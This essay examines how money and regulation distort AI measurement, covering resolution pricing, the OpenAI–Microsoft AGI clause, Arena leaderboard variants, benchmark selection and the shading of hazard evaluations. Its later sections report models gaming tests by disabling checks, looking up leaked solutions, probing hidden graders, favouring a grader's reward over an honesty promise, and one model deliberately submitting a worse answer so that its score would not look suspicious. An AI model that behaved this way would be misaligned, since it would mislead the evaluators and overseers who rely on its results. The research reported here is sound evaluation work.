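Some companies sell AI agents that answer customers' questions and charge for each case the agent resolves. In 2023, for example, the software company Intercom introduced a price of 99 cents per resolution for its agent, Fin. Charging per resolution gives the seller no reason to make answers longer, but someone has to decide what counts as resolved. Intercom counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help.

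A customer who leaves without saying whether the answer helped may be satisfied or may have given up. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 conversations. In 200, the customer confirms that the answer helped, in 400 the customer leaves without saying, and in 400 a human takes over. The buyer pays for 600 resolutions, or $594. If a quarter of the silent customers had given up, $99 of that would be for problems the agent did not solve.

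The seller could benefit from this without misreporting anything, by making a human harder to reach so that the count rises. That would be gaming. However, the buyer can check the count more easily than a buyer of tokens can, because it keeps its own records. If people call back the next day with the same question after the agent "resolved" their cases, the buyer can find them in those records and compare its count with the seller's.

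### What public buyers measure

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the US defence department, issued a strategy that names two "primary" criteria for buying AI models. One is speed, and the department's AI office must arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. The release and delivery dates are both easy to establish, which leaves little room for misreporting.

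The danger is closer to that of the builder whose punctuality bonus draws him away from careful work. A supplier or official facing a 30-day limit has less time for testing, and the strategy lists "test and evaluation" among the areas where the department must remove "blockers". It accepts this trade-off, stating that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not behave quite as intended.

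The other criterion is objectivity. The strategy rejects models whose "ideological 'tuning'" interferes with truthful answers, and it gave the AI office 90 days, until early April, to establish benchmarks for objectivity. It does not set a pass mark or specify whether the supplier or the department should run the tests. The results would depend heavily on who chose the questions and the approved answers, since people disagree far more about what counts as objective than about a date.

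The department also applies measurements to its own staff's projects. The AI office must create metrics for how much people use each system and how it affects military missions, and future funding decisions will be based "principally" on them. Use is easy to raise without any benefit, because a commander can order people to open a chatbot every morning. The effect on a mission is harder to inflate this way, but also harder to measure. Military exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI face a funding review, which gives their organisers a reason to include it whether or not it helps.

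Elsewhere in the US government, guidance on buying AI calls for plans that define measurable outcomes and give officials a more active role in monitoring them (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026, *The Law of Evaluation*). Agencies must also make sure their contracts let them test AI tools they use with the public or for important decisions.

No such rule protects private buyers. Ho and his co-authors describe a prominent law school that was about to license a new AI platform when it found a clause forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The school had AI governance experts on staff and a standing committee on AI. The company dropped the restriction after last-minute negotiations, so the clause may have been standard wording that nobody had thought about. A buyer who accepts such a clause gives up the second measurement that could check the seller's claims.

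One anecdote does not show how common these clauses are. Buyers who are free to test also do not always do so. Ho and colleagues mention a leading American law firm that tried an AI assistant for more than a year, reportedly without rigorously measuring its effect on productivity. Such a buyer has to rely on impressions or on sellers' published scores.

### The AGI clause

For several years, the largest sums that depended on an AI measurement were probably in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its main early investor. The measurement was whether OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reaching AGI would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison,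 2026).

This was a threshold payment with no agreed way to measure whether the threshold had been met. No standard test shows whether a system outperforms people at "most" valuable work, and a court would have struggled to interpret the phrase. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies set a more concrete threshold, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

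Accountants can measure profit, but the ability to generate it has to be forecast, so this definition also left room for slanted estimates. It differed greatly from the charter too. A company could earn $100 billion from a system that most people would not call generally intelligent, or build a remarkable system and earn little from it.

In October 2025 the companies changed the measurer. OpenAI would still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration, according to Microsoft (2025). Three things depended on the panel's verdict or on AGI itself:

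- OpenAI's payments to Microsoft out of its revenue would end once the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point, or after 2030 if that came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would last until AGI.

OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. The panel was a sensible answer to this conflict, but the announcement did not explain how the companies would choose its members. The new terms also lowered the stakes, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived sooner. A less noticed provision, also based on measurement, let OpenAI release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met "requisite capability criteria" that the announcement did not describe.

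Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later they amended the agreement again. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft keeps its licence until 2032 but no longer has exclusive rights. The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison infers that the AGI clause no longer applies. That is clearly right for the revenue payments, which now depend on the calendar and on OpenAI's revenue. Auditors can check that revenue, and neither company gains anything from arguing about whether a system counts as AGI.

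A newer contract may contain a similar condition. In February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and up to $35 billion later. While the terms were still under negotiation, The Information reported that the later investment would depend on OpenAI going public or reaching an AGI milestone, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026).

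The signed documents confirm half of this. According to GeekWire, which examined them, Amazon must buy the remaining shares if a stock market listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs by the end of 2028. Amazon would have five business days to pay after a Mandatory Funding Event, but the companies blacked out the definition of that term.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was not making new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire takes this as a sign that the hidden milestone is not AGI, but the remark does not settle the question, because it concerns deals that AGI would end rather than payments that AGI would trigger. The public parts of the filings do not show whether the milestone concerns technology at all, or who would decide that OpenAI had reached it.

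### Prizes, bets and pay

Prizes for AI performance often follow a written rule. The ARC Prize, a contest launched in 2024, promised its grand prize to the first team whose program solved 85% of a set of puzzles within a limit on computing power. The puzzles come from the ARC-AGI series of benchmarks, on which OpenAI is thought to have spent heavily. The prize gives contestants a strong motive to distort the score, but they have little access to the test because the organisers keep the final puzzles secret and run the programs themselves.

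Bets also give outsiders a motive to manipulate AI rankings. Polymarket, which used one airport sensor to settle bets on the temperature in Paris, has also taken bets on which company would have the best AI model at the end of a month. It settled these using a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Heating a sensor requires getting close to it, but anyone with an internet connection could vote on the models. A bettor might therefore try to move the ranking even if every AI company behaved honestly. Employees who know when a strong model will be released could also profit, which would be unfair to other bettors but wouldn't distort the ranking.

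Some employers have begun to assess how well their staff use AI. Business Insider reported in November 2025 that Meta would include employees' "AI-driven impact" in performance reviews from 2026. This rewards what employees achieve with AI rather than the scores of models they helped build. The Department of War's strategy orders the use of special pay powers to recruit AI specialists but does not tie their pay to a metric.

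Direct links between a researcher's salary and a benchmark score are harder to document, partly because companies seldom publish bonus criteria below the most senior level. An indirect link is easier to see, since many employees of AI companies own shares in them, and a model that tops the leaderboards may help to raise the shares' value. The score would then influence employees' wealth without setting a payment, and the gain from one more point would be difficult to calculate.

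### Permission to release a model

European Union law already links AI evaluation to market access. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's article that month, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could pay up to €300 million.

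A developer can release a model without the Commission's approval, but the law lets the Commission intervene afterwards if it judges that the risk justifies doing so. No single score triggers a ban, so the rule is less predictable than the sixteen-cubit mark, but developers also have no exact number to aim for.

The United States has no comparable statute, but its government has still withdrawn permission to use AI models. On 12 June 2026, citing national security, it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

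Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5. Its letter refers to an evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk of the technology ending up in the wrong hands (quoted in Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Axios calls the arrangement part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". By 1 July the government had relaxed its controls further and Anthropic had restored Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). An assessment evidently decided who could use the models, but developers can't know in advance what result would be good enough without a published pass mark.

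Members of Congress have proposed more regular procedures. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three proposals as they stood on 4 December 2026, when none was law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who takes the measurements and what happens as a result.

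Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, not the government, would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also rely on independent organisations but has no binding federal safety standards.

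The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. It is a discussion draft that followed its sponsors' outline of 19 November, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It is the only one of these proposals with support from both parties, as one of its three sponsors, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or even used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

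The Great American AI Act, another bill in Congress, would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year to publish frameworks for their most advanced AI, according to ArcaMax. Revenue is easier to verify than danger, but it may be a poor guide to danger because a small company could build a dangerous model.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest in making permission depend on a measurement. It would allow the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to enforce limits on how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. Growth is measured as the difference between two scores, so a developer close to the limit would benefit from a high score for its older model and a low score for its new one.

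## Do AI developers inflate the scores that sell their models?

Customers and investors compare AI models partly by their scores, which the companies selling the models usually publish. If a company invented a score, anyone with access to the model could repeat the test and expose the lie. Leaving out a disappointing result is much safer. Companies can also train a model for one test, which may not be dishonest. Some scores are too high because of unintended faults.

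### Meta's entries on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, became the best-known leaderboard based on users' votes. It estimates each model's strength from which opponents that model beat, so a win against a strong opponent counts for more. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means voters prefer the leading model about 64% of the time.

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and appeared on LMArena's leaderboard with an entry named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". After users questioned the entry, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the version that Meta had published for download. Meta had not misreported a result, since the votes were real and the name included the word "Experimental", but a customer who assumed that the score described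 the downloadable model would have been wrong.

Meta had also tested many versions whose rankings the public never saw. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected about 5,800 match-ups from the site between January and March 2025 and traced the unnamed models to their makers. They found 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before Llama 4's release, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main leaderboard, and academic laboratories had none.

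A company with several private variants could see how each one scored, release its favourite and leave the other results unpublished. The rules allowed this selective reporting, and it was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside about 400 public models.

### How much luck the best of 27 contains

Every score on the leaderboard includes some luck, because it depends on which users happened to vote and what they asked. Suppose a company enters several equally good models and the luck in each score is independent and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of *σ* points. If the company publishes only the highest score, then on average:

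- published score = true strength + *k* × *σ*

The multiplier *k* grows with the number of entries, though more and more slowly. For 27 entries it is almost exactly 2, so the published score is about two standard deviations too high.

| Equally good entries | *k* | Inflation if *σ* is 11 points | Inflation if *σ* is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
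| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

The two values of *σ* come from opposite sides of a dispute. Singh and several of her co-authors work for Cohere, which competes with Meta, and they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, which implies a *σ* of about 11 if these are the usual 95% margins. LMArena calculated in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes would inflate the best score by about 11 points, which implies a *σ* of about 5.

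LMArena correctly objected that the copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores did not really differ. With a *σ* of 11, two identical models would differ by 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a company that can publish the higher of two scores still benefits from such chance differences. Here, four other models ranked between the two copies.

A 22-point advantage would raise a model's share of votes against an equal opponent only from 50% to about 53%. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation that produced much larger gains, but they report them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena argues in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation's result depends entirely on how much the variants' scores spread out, a number the researchers chose.

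The note also points out that variants can differ in quality as well as luck. Suppose real differences between a company's 27 variants have a standard deviation of 11 points, the same as the luck. The best score would then be about 31 points above the average variant's, with half of that gap due to a better model and half to luck. LMArena considers helping companies find their best model part of a benchmark's job, and the half due to quality deceives nobody if the company releases the model it tested.

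The inflation from luck also shrinks as people keep voting. If Arena pools 3,000 votes from before the release with 3,000 new ones, the inflation halves, and after 27,000 new votes only a tenth is left. But a company may get most of its publicity in the first few days.

The researchers did not establish how much Meta gained, because they never saw the private scores. They also complained that only favoured companies knew about private testing. LMArena replied that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any company could take part if there was capacity, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models since the start of 2025.

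Arena has since tightened some of its rules. Under the version dated 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that makes a model available early on Arena must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if it is not. Once testing of a public model begins, the company cannot stop it, and Arena publishes the result. A later version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, omits a sentence that let companies choose the standing instructions given to a public model during the test.

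These changes deal well with a case like Llama 4's customised entry but do less about unpublished scores. Companies may still test several private variants and withdraw them, although Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result permanently.

### Choosing which tests to mention

A company can achieve much the same effect without private testing by choosing which benchmarks to advertise. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests and chance decides which does better on each. Each model will score higher on about ten, so each company can publish only those results and truthfully claim to lead on every test it reports.

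Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark in the main announcements of 139 models that eleven developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 146 (63%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 appeared in the announcement of only one model. The most common benchmark, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A customer who wants to compare two models will therefore often find no benchmark reported for both.

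Developers also describe the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 54% of the announcements that used it presented it as a coding test. Others listed it under reasoning, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, once used it to show "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Thirty-six of the benchmarks came wholly or partly from a developer that used them to test its own model, and OpenAI advertised ten of its own.

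Known faults seem to do little to reduce a test's appeal. In July 2025 reviewers at the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in a popular benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, had answers that published research directly contradicted. A model could lose a mark for answering such a question correctly. More than 60% of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after the FutureHouse report.

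Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements serve as marketing at least as much as measurement. Their data fit that view but cannot show that companies hid bad results, because nobody outside a company knows which tests it ran and left out. Developers also have innocent reasons to report different benchmarks. A model that makes images needs different tests from one that writes software, and a developer with a new kind of product may have to write a test for it. The study also excluded model cards, the longer technical documents in which developers often report more results.

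### Practice and leaked answers

Instead of choosing among scores, a developer can train its model to get a better one. Researchers make an important distinction between training on the test task, where the model practises the kind of question the test contains, and data contamination, where its training data includes the test's actual questions and answers.

A school pupil who works through old exam papers is training on the test task, and one who has seen this year's paper is in the position of a contaminated model. The two may get the same mark, but an examiner could tell them apart with new questions. The table gives invented scores for three models that start with the same ability:

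| Preparation | Published test | New questions of the same kind | Other tasks that need the same ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Practised this kind of question | 80 | 80 | 63 |
| Met the test's answers | 80 | 60 | 60 |

The model trained on similar questions has become better at answering them, so its score misleads only someone who takes it as evidence of a broader ability. The contaminated model, which was trained on the test questions themselves, has learned nothing that would help it answer a new one.

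In a controlled experiment, Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on the same amount of material but varied the share that came from Chatbot Arena conversations. They then tested the versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions in the style of the Arena leaderboard. The version trained without Arena material won 23.5% of its comparisons, and the version trained on 70% Arena material won 49.9%. The Arena material brought little benefit on other tasks, so most of the gain was specific to this kind of test.

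LMArena objected that the experiment isn't evidence about scores on its leaderboard, because ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The researchers point to a correlation of 98.6% between the two rankings. LMArena's objection is still reasonable, because the correlation describes how closely the rankings normally agree, and a model trained specifically for one might not do as well on the other. That would be another case of Goodhart's law.

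Companies have a second reason to test privately. Arena shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models to help them improve, so a company with more variants gets more practice material. In the experiment, when Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of the site's questions it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

Contamination is harder to attribute to a company's intentions. A developer could cheat by deliberately training on the answers, but developers also train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, and most popular benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that anyone can read there. Baack and colleagues note that academic publication takes months, which leaves time for a benchmark's contents to spread before developers adopt it. A company may therefore publish a contaminated score without knowing it, although it can check much more easily than its customers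 because it has the training data.

One protection against leaked answers is to use only questions written after the model's training ended. Another is to change a test slightly and see whether the score drops. Studies that Baack and colleagues cite have found that very small changes to a dataset can greatly reduce performance. Such a drop shows that the score depends on details of the test, but leaked answers are only one possible cause, since a model that had practised a narrow style of question might fail in the same way.

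### Models that cheat without instructions

Many newer tests give a model tools, such as a web browser and the ability to run programs, and let it work through a long task. The model can also use these tools to score points without doing the task. Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched the Center's records of past tests for such cases and published the results in late 2025.

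They define cheating as a model succeeding by exploiting a mismatch between the skill a test was meant to measure and the way its designers built it, which makes the result invalid. The definition does not require intent. It covers solution contamination, in which the model finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring.

| Test | What models did | Share of records in which cheating produced a success |
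|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Searched the internet for published solutions | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Looked up a later version of the program, which already contained the repair | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled the checks that a repair had to pass | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (exploiting known security flaws) | Crashed the server by flooding it instead of using the flaw | 4.8% |

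These rates are minimums, because the search may have missed some cases. Cheating would barely change a model's score on the first two tests, but it could matter on the last. For example, if models had succeeded in 24% of their attempts on that test, one success in five would have been false.

The model on CVE-Bench did crash the server, but not in a way that showed the skill the test was meant to measure. Even an accurate record of its successes would therefore overstate its skill. The false successes favour the company that made the model, even though the company did not run the test and may not know about them. The Center, which ran the test, sells no models and had no reason to want a high score.

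### How training can teach a model to please its grader

Such behaviour may come from the way developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do the task well, but it may instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. These two outcomes look the same as long as the grader rewards good work.

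Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of its training. One of their experiments worked like this:

1. They made two copies of the same version.
2. They trained the first copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents stated the reverse.
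3. They gave both copies a programming task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor.
4. They counted how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promise broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

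A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have broken the promise less often in the first case than in the second. Both versions broke it more often in the first case, and the difference was much larger for the late version. The documents had to give the two authorities opposing preferences because, in early trials, models that read about only one authority's preference inferred that others shared it. A model that was trying to please its users would then have behaved like one that was trying to please its grader.

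The researchers repeated the comparison with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the o3 versions increasingly followed the grader's preference as training continued, while their response to other authorities changed little. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that rewarded cheating on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

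These versions of o3 had received no safety training, and OpenAI did not release them in that form. The experiments covered only coding and similar tasks and did not measure whether anyone's benchmark scores were too high. But a benchmark's scoring program resembles a grader in training, so a model that has learned to satisfy graders would probably satisfy the program too, whether or not its work was good.

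There are signs of this in finished models. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model put code into its trial submissions to reveal the hidden checks. METR, which ran the test, detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tried in the same setup. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's account of a Claude Mythos model that gained access to the correct answers without permission. The model wrote in its reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious, so it submitted a deliberately worse solution. An evaluator who looked only for impossibly good results would have missed that case.

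### Benchmark scores and office work

If benchmark scores are inflated, models should do worse on work that nobody could have prepared for. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested models on tasks from its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, where 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. A later test included their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks.

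A model can lead on benchmarks and still do worse than an employee without its developer having inflated the scores, because many benchmarks are designed to compare new models with older ones, not with people. Models with similar totals can also have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software tests alone, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164, while Astra set a record in mathematics. Even if every score was reported honestly, an office that needs more programming than mathematics would therefore get more from Fable.

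Benchmarks also tend to leave out things that real work requires, because their designers favour tasks that are easy to mark. Epoch's tasks required models to gather background information and use judgement. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other AI models and gave them too little room to reply, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In another, Fable 5.1 designed a chart that was too cluttered to use, although it had plenty of examples of Epoch's style. Neither failure suggests that anyone tampered with a benchmark. Hong and colleagues do list training for the test as one reason why scores overstate usefulness, but they give these other reasons too.

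### When preparation produces real ability

Companies have a good defence of much of this behaviour. If a test contains useful tasks, training a model for it makes the model more useful, just as a pupil who practises for a driving test learns to drive. LMArena has made this argument on behalf of the companies that use its leaderboard, writing that if early testing and data help developers satisfy millions of people's preferences, that is "a positive thing" (quoted by The Decoder).

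The argument is strongest where the test is close to what customers want. People who vote for clear and friendly answers presumably like to receive them, so a model that wins more votes may well be a better product. The argument is weaker where voters reward answers they would not choose on reflection, such as confident but wrong ones. It also does not justify training one model for the leaderboard and selling another.

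If preparation has produced a broader ability, performance should also improve on tasks that brought no reward. In the Indian schools where teachers earned bonuses for results in mathematics and language, scores in science and social studies rose too. The Arena experiment showed little improvement on unrewarded tasks, but it was small and tested only one kind of training.

Mathematics provides much stronger evidence that high scores can reflect real ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. It adds that the model had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose answers could not have leaked because nobody had found them. The same announcement gives scores of 99.9% and 100% on two other benchmarks. A better model could hardly score higher, so these two are of little use for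 comparing the best models.

### Is money the cause?

Research on AI scores shows that companies have chances to inflate their scores and sometimes do, but it does not compare scores that earn a lot of money with scores that earn little. By contrast, Fisman and Wei could link missing imports to money because some products were taxed more than others, and Jacob and Levitt could compare Chicago's schools before and after the tests began to matter more.

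The closest thing to a comparison between commercial and academic developers is the number of private variants they tested on Chatbot Arena. Meta tested 27, and academic laboratories tested none. Commercial pressure would explain the difference, but so would LMArena's simpler explanation that large companies develop more models. Singh and colleagues also suspected that some laboratories did not know they could take part in private testing.

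The choice of benchmarks gives no clear answer either. Baack and colleagues found that 24% of the benchmarks used for closed models appeared only once, compared with 55% for fully open-source models, which anyone can inspect and reuse. If companies picked unusual tests mainly to attract customers, one would expect the closed models, which they sell access to, to have the higher share. However, the data included only ten fully open-source models and 35 closed ones, so a benchmark had fewer chances to appear a second time among the open ones.

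The o3 experiments come closest to isolating an incentive, because the researchers changed what the grader supposedly rewarded and kept the rest as similar as they could. But the incentive was a reward in training, not a payment to a company. Companies may train more heavily with graders to get higher scores to advertise, or because it is the best way they know to make a model useful. The experiments cannot distinguish between these motives.

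A benchmark that suddenly became important to customers would offer a better test. Researchers could write new questions of the same kind, keep them secret, and compare models' scores on the public and secret questions before and after the change. If scores on the public questions rose above scores on the secret ones only after the change, and mainly for companies that sell models, financial incentive would be the most likely explanation.

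## Are the tests that can block a release shaded downwards?

Developers have a reason to want low scores on hazard evaluations, unlike on benchmarks, because a high score may oblige them to add safeguards, limit who can use the model or postpone its release. Any distortion should therefore tend to make models look safer than they are. Developers are also well placed to influence the results, because they usually set the thresholds, run most of the tests and interpret them.

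Inventing a result would be dangerous because the staff who ran the test would know. Shading one is easier because these tests leave a lot to judgement.

### From a test result to a release decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary policy that links capability thresholds to safeguards. Two of these thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, concern chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it to develop a new weapon without recruiting one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could guide the work.

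A decision goes through five stages:

1. Staff choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability.
2. Testers try to get the model to perform those tasks as well as it can, which researchers call elicitation.
3. Experts judge whether the results rule out the threshold.
4. Company officers accept or reject that judgement.
5. If the model has crossed the threshold, the company applies the matching safeguards.

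Testers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that resemble parts of the work, and somebody has to judge how close the resemblance is. Anthropic used to specify its tests in advance. In October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough below the threshold, reasoning that fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious. The current policy does not specify in detail which tests will be used to make the decision.

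Elicitation can greatly change a result. A model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), so two testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model if one allows a single attempt and the other allows ten. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, including taking the best of several attempts and asking the model to reason step by step. It judged that there was a low risk that it had seriously underestimated its models.

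That omission made the models look weaker, as a developer would prefer, but Anthropic disclosed it voluntarily, and hurried work would explain it equally well. It would be stronger evidence of shading if a company used these techniques on the benchmarks it advertises but not in its hazard evaluations. The same revision of the policy dropped a rule setting aside 1% of computing power for elicitation. Testers must now match the effort that real attackers would make, which is a better standard in principle but harder for an outsider to check.

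When a model is close to a threshold, ruling that it has not crossed is also a matter of opinion. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that such decisions had become "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, much as it would have had to if the model had crossed the threshold. A company has less to gain from a favourable verdict if it does this extra work either way.

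Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of its scaling policy, make the final decisions on the company's regular risk reports and on the release plans that follow from them. They then inform the board and the trust that helps oversee the company. A report needs the approval of the board and the trust only if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too. The chief executive is also responsible for the company's commercial success, and so has to weigh both the risks and the commercial interests.

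How much a company gains by staying below a threshold depends on what happens above it. For CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content), access controls and protection against theft of the model. For CB-2, it promises protection at least as strong over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers. It recommends much stricter security against well-resourced attackers for the whole industry, but does not promise to adopt it alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the rewrite of February 2026 also dropped a commitment to pause, though it did not lower any existing safeguards. Because the weaker promise requires less of Anthropic above a threshold, it also gives the company less reason to shade a result downwards.

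### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released one model in two forms on 9 November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing useful work in those fields can apply for Mythos. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

Part of the evidence came from a trial in which teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks for up to 16 hours. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another concerned rare earths. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests of a model:

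| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest feasibility score that graders have given any report | 3 out of 10 |
| Participants who said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model | 27 of 32 |
| Graders' estimate of the time needed to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days |
| The same estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 | 8.4 working days |

Assuming an eight-hour working day, the model let the teams do in two days what would otherwise have taken fifteen, making them about seven and a half times as fast. Judging by the low feasibility scores, however, the resulting plans would seldom have worked. Anthropic also found that the model cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. It concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but a poor judge of which details mattered.

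The verdict therefore depends on which figures matter most. The time saved was large and had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, but on feasibility the model fell well short of a world-leading specialist. Judging by feasibility fits the definition of CB-2 better. But the teams also had significant problems with the software around the model, which may have lowered the scores, so a determined user with better software might get more out of the same model.

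Mowshowitz agrees that the model had not crossed CB-2, but says that Anthropic should make clear what higher number would have changed the answer. If a company decides case by case, outsiders can't look for shaded results bunched near a known threshold, as historians can with flood readings at sixteen cubits, the level set in law. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability, since each model scores slightly higher than the last and each increase looks tolerable.

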